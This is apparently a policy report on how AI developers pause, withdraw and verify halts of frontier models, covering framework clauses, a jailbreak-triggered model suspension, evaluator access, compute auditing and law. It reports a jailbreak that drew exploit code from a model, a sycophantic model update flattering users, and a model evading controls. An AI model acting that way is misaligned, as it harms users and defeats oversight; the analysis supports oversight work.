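The right measure depends on the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering a model's outputs to stop the spread of dangerous biological or chemical designs, and limiting how much it can produce when the harm depends on volume, as with misinformation. If the model is trying to evade its controls, filtering customers' requests won't help much, and the developer probably has to remove its access to tools or shut it down.

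A developer can also use a weak measure to limit harm while it prepares a strong one. Suppose a faulty model gives 1,000 harmful answers an hour, and restoring the earlier version takes 24 hours and has no effect until it is complete. The model will give 24,000 harmful answers in that time. If new instructions cut the rate by 60% after the first hour, the total falls to 1,000 + 23 × 400, or 10,200.

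Deleting the weights protects customers no better than a full suspension. It mainly guards against theft and against a later decision to bring the model back. O'Brien and colleagues list a milder way to guard against redeployment, which is to ban it until an independent review approves it. This would set a condition for restarting, which most pauses in 2026 lacked.

### Framework clauses on released models

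In their study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework did not address de-deployment and that Anthropic's treated it as a last resort. The finding about OpenAI still holds for version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it must check the information and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". The framework doesn't specify what happens to the model if the review finds them insufficient.

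Readers can infer a duty to withdraw from OpenAI's requirement that any model at the High threshold have sufficient safeguards. But the requirement applies to models "before they are deployed", so OpenAI could argue that it met the condition on launch day. The board can reverse decisions, presumably including a decision to launch a model.

In May 2026 OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework added that the company keeps an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and that its response teams "take action to mitigate and contain incidents" where necessary. That could include withdrawing a model, but OpenAI doesn't name withdrawal as a step. OpenAI also records, for each model, the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Those conditions would make good triggers for withdrawal, but for models under the EU's AI Act the stated consequence is a new risk assessment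 and, as appropriate, an updated report.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would withdraw a model only as a last resort, if no interim measure was good enough. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that procedure. The optional pause in version 3.4 could cover a model already on sale, but it does not commit Anthropic to withdrawing it.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee that its protections against known chemical and biological weapons will remain good enough, because attackers keep adapting. That is realistic, but it increases the need for a promise about what Anthropic will do if the protections fail, and the company's plan for this threshold doesn't include one.

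The release clauses of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in the wording METR quoted in December 2025, are hard to apply after launch:

- Google DeepMind releases a model only after an internal body finds the safety case adequate. If a new attack undermines the safety case a month later, this clause doesn't settle whether the model has to come off the market.
- Meta's rule for a model at its "high" threshold is "Do not release", which is clear before launch and gives no instruction afterwards.
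- xAI's numerical limits on harmful and dishonest answers would be the easiest to extend, because staff can rerun the same two tests on a model in service. But xAI describes these limits as ones it "may utilize".

Microsoft's promise to "pause development and deployment" if it can't mitigate a risk fits a released model better, since a company can pause a service that is already running.

These gaps make sense in documents that developers wrote mainly to decide whether to launch. A developer could fill them with one rule requiring it to restrict a model within a set number of hours after confirming that the safeguards the model needs have failed. The rule would allow only uses for which the remaining safeguards are adequate. Engineers could still choose how to restrict the model.

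### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House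 Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and that foreign users would have needed an export licence.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic did so because the order took effect at once and, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

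Of the six measures, the government ordered a limit on who had access, but Anthropic couldn't apply that limit and had to carry out a full suspension. O'Brien and colleagues had noted in 2023 that restricting groups of users depends on knowing who the users are, and that people who reach a model through another company's application are especially hard to identify. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

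The return of Mythos supports this explanation and suggests that a developer that knows its customers can bring back part of a service sooner. Mythos had few users, who were already vetted, and on 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable.

According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic had at first received only verbal evidence.

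Anthropic disputed that this justified recalling a model. It found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, suspending Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used another model.

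These tests don't show that Fable was harmless. A bypass that researchers have tried only on simple flaws might work on harder ones, and the government had to decide three days after the model's release. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. It was in a legal fight with the government over its designation in March as a supply chain risk, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge either side's motives. The government's case would be easier to assess if it had published the evidence.

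Anthropic also objected more broadly that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, essentially all new releases of frontier models would halt. This argument seems right against recalling a model for any jailbreak at all. It is weaker against a short suspension while investigators find out how serious a jailbreak is, although the 18-day suspension was not very short.

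Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models while the two were unavailable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension began. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the model's return to a single safety filter, a new classifier Anthropic trained that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards. But Anthropic also announced closer cooperation with the government that day, including earlier access to new models and a large share of computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter referred only to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, so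 outsiders can't tell whether the filter would have been enough without the other commitments.

The filter also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When this happens, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This is an automatic return to an earlier model for one request at a time, and it is much less disruptive than a suspension.

Anthropic cited no framework clause when it suspended the models or when it restored them, and its policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks by users. The suspension therefore provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would withdraw a model under its own rules, but it shows that a leading developer can withdraw a new flagship model from all its customers within about a day.

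Anthropic concluded that the industry needs a common way to judge jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on the third, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its overall score would depend on how the scale weighs the two.

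For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic says it will begin "deploying preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. It doesn't say what severity score would lead it to suspend a model. The score would be more useful as a trigger if each level had a minimum response.

### The GPT-4o rollback and two earlier cases

In April 2025, OpenAI voluntarily withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

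OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full timeline:

- The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday.
- It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- On Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

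OpenAI had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

The Preparedness Framework wasn't the reason for the rollback. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework. That probably made no difference, because a model can flatter people without being dangerously persuasive as OpenAI had defined it.

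OpenAI concluded that it should treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well. This is a lower standard of proof than it had applied before, and it resembles the "cannot rule out" trigger for dangerous capabilities. The rollback went smoothly, mainly because OpenAI had a recent, familiar version without the fault.

O'Brien and colleagues mention two cases from before any company had a safety framework. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica in 2022 because it made things up.

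| Model | Time in use before the withdrawal began | Who decided | Framework clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | 16 hours | Microsoft | No framework existed |
| Galactica, 2022 | Three days | Meta | No framework existed |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About four days | OpenAI | None cited |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Three days | US government; Anthropic extended it to all users | None cited |

In all four cases, the model had been in use for less than a week. These withdrawals are good evidence that companies can act quickly, but weak evidence about what would happen with a model that customers had relied on for a year.

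### Why withdrawing is harder than holding back

Withdrawing a model disrupts customers more than holding back a new one, because they may have built a business on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and drive them to competitors, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They expect this problem to grow as more people use AI models for more sensitive work, which will put developers under more pressure to leave a dangerous model running.

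A company can limit the harm of withdrawing a model by exempting customers who can't safely do without it. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, users build agents on a company's model, and some use them to destabilise a small country. The company cuts the number of requests users can make each hour, but exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies.

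Exempting some customers from the withdrawal works here because the danger comes from other users. It works badly if the fault is in the model, because the exempted customers are then the ones the fault could harm most. They need a substitute, such as an older model or trained staff, and they need to test it before the withdrawal. An application may behave differently on an older model, so an untested fallback may fail too.

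Contracts can also slow a withdrawal. Suppose a hospital's contract guarantees 60 days' notice before its supplier retires a model, and the supplier finds a serious danger in the model. Unless the contract has an exception for emergencies, the supplier has to break it or leave the model running for another 60 days. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers include the right to make such withdrawals in their contracts and explain it to customers early. A customer who knows that a model may be withdrawn without notice has a reason to prepare a substitute, but may also choose a supplier that doesn't reserve that right.

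When a model is also offered through cloud partners, withdrawing it involves those companies too. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it gave a date for its own services but promised access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft only "as quickly as possible". A similar delay could be dangerous if the developer were trying to shut the model down. The developer needs to be able to stop the model on every platform, and should test that it can. O'Brien and colleagues also urge caution with partners that have access to the weights, because they could keep running the model after the developer had stopped.

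The burden of proof also tends to shift after launch. The model stays on sale unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and customers, sales staff and investors all have reasons to dispute the evidence. A developer could correct for this by giving each release an expiry date and keeping the model available after that date only if staff renew the safety case. OpenAI already decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but the models stay on the market even if the report is overdue.

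The disruption caused by withdrawing a model makes caution before launch more valuable. Suppose a three-week delay costs a developer $100 million in sales, while a three-week suspension a year later costs it the same amount and costs its customers another $400 million in disruption. If further tests during the delay would avoid the suspension, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of a later suspension is above 20%. A developer that counts only its own lost sales would never choose the delay, because it would lose $100 million for certain to avoid only a chance of losing the same amount.

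### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Anyone who downloads them has a complete copy and can run it on their own computers without permission. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable".

None of the six measures affects those copies. The developer's filters run on its own servers, so people who download the model can run it without them. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. It can also delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, which may stop some new downloads, but people can keep using the copies they already have. Anthropic could respond to the Amazon report by adding a classifier to Fable, but if the developer of an open model had released a similar fix, people with bad intentions could have kept using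 the old version.

This permanence also has an advantage for companies that run a downloaded model, since they can't lose it overnight because of a government order or a decision by the developer. But attackers can keep using their copies for the same reason.

A mistake in testing lasts much longer if the developer publishes the model's weights. Suppose a developer wrongly clears a dangerous model. If it offers the model only as a service, then notices the danger and suspends access after 30 days, people have had the model for a month. If it has published the weights and they stay useful for three years, people have the model for about 36 times as long. To keep the expected length of exposure the same, the developer would have to cut the chance of wrongly clearing the model by the same factor, for example from 3.6% to 0.1%, and few tests of dangerous capabilities are anywhere near that reliable.

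The developer also has to allow for what others may do to the model later. Suppose that each year, better tools and fine-tuning double what a fixed set of weights can do. A developer that retests its closed model every six months and can withdraw it has to allow for growth by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so it can release the model at up to about 71% of the danger level. If it releases open weights that stay in use for three years, it has to allow for growth by a factor of 2³, or 8, so the limit falls to 12.5%. Real capabilities don't grow this neatly, but an open release needs a much wider margin.

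OpenAI's framework counts the release of weights as a significant change to how people can use a model, which can require a new assessment even if the model itself hasn't changed. That assessment should include tests of fine-tuned versions, because an attacker with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

A developer can also offer a model as a service for some months before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can still correct faults found in ordinary use. Some dangers would be missed because they appear only when people can modify the model freely or combine it with tools that don't exist yet.

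An open model can force another company to withdraw a closed one. In a second scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to devise attacks on the filters of a rival company's more capable model. The rival can't repair its filters fast enough, so it withdraws its model. It considers keeping access open for trusted customers but decides against it, because attackers might use the leaked model to break into their accounts. Since the leaked model stays in circulation, the rival trains its defences against a copy of it before restoring service.

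## How outsiders can check a pause

To check a pause, an outsider needs to know whether the pause was required, whether the work stopped and whether the restart was justified. The developer holds most of the evidence on all three. Customers notice at once when a developer withdraws a model from sale, but people outside the company may not notice if it stops a training run, or if it announces a stop and carries on.

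| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Was a pause due? | Test results, the state of the safeguards, and the framework version in force that day | The developer and, in part, outside testers |
| Did the work stop? | Records of which jobs ran on which chips, and saved versions of the model | The developer, and any cloud company that rents it chips |
| Was the restart justified? | The restart condition, and proof that the developer met it | The developer |

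### Whether a pause was due

Public information for checking a pause comes mainly from Anthropic's Risk Reports and from system cards, in which developers report a new model's test results. Developers decide what goes into both, and they usually publish a system card when they release the model, after any pre-release pause has ended.

These documents can also be hard to reconcile. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic says it doesn't consider the model to have met the company's threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the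 system card covers only one model and the prospectus is about where the research is going.

Anthropic's promises to delay are triggered only if this threshold is reached and a second condition, which depends on its competitors, is also met. The prospectus suggests that the threshold may have been reached.

Anthropic's policy requires some outside review of such judgements. At least one external reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and they publish comments on the reasoning, the conclusions and the redactions. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

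External reviewers can't block the report or any plans that follow from it. They may receive the report a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, its executives have already approved the report and the plans. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. This check could catch a missed deadline or approval, but not a bad decision that followed the rules.

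METR has reviewed the chapter on automated research in two of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the small sample in a staff survey and to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

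METR reached these views after seeing private evidence, and it was willing to disagree with the company publicly. But the second review appeared 113 days after the date it assessed. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, based on dates in The Indian Express. If a pause had been due in July, outsiders would have learned of it almost four months late.

Anthropic's redactions also prevent readers from checking much of METR's reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and that it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

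### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which should include whether the company keeps to a pause. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator, METR is there by invitation. METR was the only evaluator with this level of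 access in October, although a later press report says SecureBio and Accenture have it too.

OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes them as credible partners doing valuable work, but notes that none is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That responsibility would include checking a pause.

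| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
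| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations, attacks on safeguards and model behaviour | Terms not settled in October |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, including of supporting evidence |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported |
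| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests after training, over six weeks | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | General findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Neither company has announced that any of these evaluators can halt a training run. The evaluators can influence a decision only by persuading executives or publishing their findings, so their right to publish matters a great deal.

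Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

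At OpenAI, the larger problem for checking a pause is the assessors' limited access to information. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it is unfavourable, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the company can still withhold it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would probably be the best record of any staff disagreement over whether to stop a run. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

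Anthropic's financial ties to its outside evaluators are a concern. The company pays Faculty directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. METR is a nonprofit, but it too depends on Anthropic for continued access.

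### Whether the work stopped

A withheld release is fairly easy to check, because customers can see which models are on sale. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Nobody could have counted Google's training runs from public information. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, and the public learned the details only when METR published them in November.

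Watching a data centre from outside would do little to confirm a pause. During most pauses in 2026, the developer kept serving customers and let other research continue. It could move chips from the paused run to that work, so the building's electricity use might hardly change.

The developer's own computing records would show much more. Companies that run large clusters use software to assign jobs to chips, and its logs can show who started each job, when, and on how many chips. An auditor could compare the total with the capacity the developer owns or rents. If the developer has *N* chips, the pause lasts *t* hours, and the auditor can account for a share *c* of the capacity, then the most computing that could have gone into hidden training is

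- *N* × *t* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a developer with 500,000 chips announces a 30-day pause, during which it has 360 million chip-hours available. If an auditor can account for 98% of them, 7.2 million remain unaccounted for. A pre-training run on 100,000 chips for 60 days takes 144 million chip-hours, so the developer could have done at most 5% of it in secret. But a reinforcement learning run on 5,000 chips for 30 days takes only 3.6 million, so the developer could have hidden two of them. To rule out even one, the auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the capacity. Auditors can therefore use computing records to confirm a pause like Anthropic's delay in pre-training more reliably than the smaller pauses in reinforcement learning that both companies reported last summer.

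A developer could also evade the logs by labeling a training job as something else, or by training on rented chips that it hasn't told the auditor about. The auditor can look for mislabeled jobs by inspecting a sample, and for undisclosed chips by comparing the logs with cloud companies' bills, which the developer doesn't write.

An evaluator could also check a pause with little effort by using saved versions of the model. When the pause begins, the developer could give the evaluator a checksum of the model's weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the weights change. If the run later resumes from a file with the same checksum, it made no progress during the pause. The evaluator would still need the logs, because somebody could have trained a copy in the meantime.

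Anthropic has already shown outsiders some records of this kind. According to thezvi, METR received figures on training compute in many areas and interviewed about 15 staff for its November report. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that this investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators. METR's embedded team may therefore not have the same data.

One sentence reporting that no large pre-training run started before January could confirm the delay in pre-training. Competitors would learn almost nothing beyond what Amodei has already announced, so Anthropic would have little reason to redact that sentence. Explaining whether a pause is due is harder, because it requires evidence about what speeds up a company's research, which is also what its competitors most want to know.

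### Whether the restart was justified

For the restart, outsiders have mostly had the company's own account, and after OpenAI's September pause they got it only once work had resumed.

METR's work at OpenAI may provide some evidence afterwards. METR will have access to saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and to records of the model's behaviour and the monitoring. If this is the run that OpenAI held back until 28 August, METR could check whether the model later behaved as well as OpenAI had hoped. Transluce also plans a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will cover how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions.

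Evaluators would be more useful if they could comment before work resumed. To do that, they need a testable condition for resuming, set on the day the pause begins, before anyone knows which tests the developer will pass. Anthropic set no such condition for its delay in pre-training, so METR may be able to see how much progress the company has made but has no published standard for judging it.

### What employees can report

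Employees often know sooner than any evaluator whether a run has stopped. Under Anthropic's policy, they can report a breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets quarterly updates on all such reports. Anthropic also commits not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections don't let employees stop a run, though under OpenAI's 30-minute rule the teams on call can pause one themselves.

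An engineer who discovers that a run has continued during an announced pause may want to tell an outside evaluator. At Anthropic, staff can talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about a few excluded subjects. At OpenAI, an engineer who isn't on the pre-approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

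Even if that conversation takes place, Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also means the engineer can't raise the matter without OpenAI finding out.

Fear of dismissal could also discourage reports. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would weaken employee reporting whatever the reason for the dismissals.

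### When the developer changes the clause

All of these checks compare what a company does with what it promised, and the company can change the promise before it applies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last one redefined the threshold for automated research a week before the date of the models that METR assessed from the August report. A claim that a model crossed that threshold in summer 2026 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which definition it uses.

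Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so outsiders may first see a weaker clause on the day it takes effect.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard shortly before first applying it. On 14 May 2025, it removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, and later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic reasonably explained in the log that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model would add little to it. Still, an outsider checking the release against the policy would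 have been using a standard revised less than a month earlier.

Change logs can also be hard to follow. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but later dropped the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the main version history didn't explicitly mention the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. The log in version 3.4 lists the decision under 31 March 2025, with the explanation that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. This is still more than some developers provide. Zhu found that xAI has published no account of its revisions.

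A developer could make its pause clause harder to evade by promising that any weaker version will take effect only after 90 days and won't apply to models already in training. Outsiders would have time to object, and executives couldn't respond to a worrying test result by rewriting the rule. But the company would also have to keep any badly designed threshold, such as Anthropic's early one for self-copying models, for another three months. It could allow faster changes to such thresholds if an independent body agreed. At Anthropic that body could be the trust, which the company must now consult on changes to the policy but whose approval it doesn't need.

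## What law can compel

A developer that ignores its own safety framework may lose the trust of its staff and customers, but the framework itself gives nobody outside the company a right to make it stop. A pause is enforceable only if six conditions hold:

- An outsider can establish with evidence that the trigger has occurred.
- The duty binds a named party.
- The required action is clear enough for a judge to tell whether it happened.
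- Somebody is entitled to complain to a body that can act.
- The penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule.
- The developer can't rewrite the duty once it applies.

The table applies this test to the two best-known company clauses and to the rules of the European Union.

| | OpenAI's clause for Critical models | Anthropic's Appendix A | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI judges its own model against vague wording | Anthropic judges its own model and its rivals' progress | The European Commission can evaluate the model itself |
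| Party bound | OpenAI | Anthropic | Any company that offers a powerful enough general-purpose model in the EU |
| Action | "Halt further development", which OpenAI doesn't define | Delay development and deployment until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Who can complain | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | The Commission acts; companies that build on the model can complain to it |
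| Penalty | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Rewriting | OpenAI can revise the clause | Anthropic's board can approve a new version without notice | The developer can change its own risk criteria, but not the law |

On their own, the companies' clauses clearly meet only one condition, which is that they name a party. Appendix A has the weaker trigger, because a court would need evidence about several companies' unreleased models to decide whether Anthropic had a lead. Both clauses lack a complainant and a penalty, but a statute can supply them, as California's does.

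### California's fine for breaking your own framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

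The law makes a company's promise enforceable but doesn't require the company to strengthen it. A developer must describe in its framework its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use, but it doesn't have to promise a pause.

In the earlier example, a company's model crosses a threshold on 1 March and safeguards are due on 1 June. If the company's framework contains Anthropic's 2025 promise to "pause training" and no interim measures are good enough, the attorney general has to prove that the company crossed the threshold, lacked the safeguards and kept training. The attorney general could prove all of this with test results and computing logs. If the framework says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing", the attorney general has to prove that its executives didn't strongly consider it, and the company could probably defend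 itself with the minutes of one serious meeting.

Anthropic switched to the optional wording 54 days after SB 53 took effect. Nothing it has published suggests the law was the reason, and the fines are too small to be a strong motive. But a law that penalizes companies only for breaking their commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every framework to state what the developer will do if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

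It's also unclear which documents SB 53 requires companies to follow. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework, whose risk processes mostly exclude models still in training. Both companies could argue that the law obliges them to follow only these two frameworks. The attorney general could answer that the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the companies' better-known policies fit the definition.

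A developer can also change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In the hypothetical case, the company could adopt a weaker clause on 2 March, keep training the model, and publish the clause on 1 April.

SB 53 may be more useful against false announcements. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced a pause and secretly continued training could break this rule even if no framework clause had required the pause. That matters because most of the pauses in 2026 didn't follow from a clause.

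### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the law itself required this pause in deployment, a company couldn't avoid it by writing a vaguer policy. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's approach. It also lowers the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

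New York gave up the part of the act that would have mattered most for pauses when it dropped the "unreasonable risk" standard. The case for the change is that companies can plan for one set of duties in two large states, and that the standard would have been hard to apply to a technology with few agreed tests. Courts apply standards of reasonableness to other dangerous products, usually after somebody has been hurt, and it would have been useful to find out whether they could do so before a launch.

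Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which could help the state obtain evidence. An attorney general who has only a company's public statements may never learn that a training run continued, but an auditor with the computing records could find out. The auditor would still be checking the company's conduct against its own policy, however. If that policy makes a pause optional, the audit can confirm that the company followed it without showing whether the company should have stopped training.

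### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms to health, safety, security or society. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories that find the risks unacceptable must take measures before proceeding and, if necessary, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

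The Code is partly a self-assessment, because each signatory defines how much risk it will accept. It is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign. But the Act applies to non-signatories too, and it doesn't leave the final judgement to the developer. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect in August 2026, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A developer that refuses can be fined.

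European rules therefore cover de-deployment, which most company frameworks barely address, but they give regulators much less control over training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a model that a company uses only for internal research may never count as being on the market. In the invented case, a signatory that kept training between March and June would probably break its promise under the Code. The Commission might still have no power to order a halt, particularly if the company was training the model in California and had no plans to sell it in Europe.

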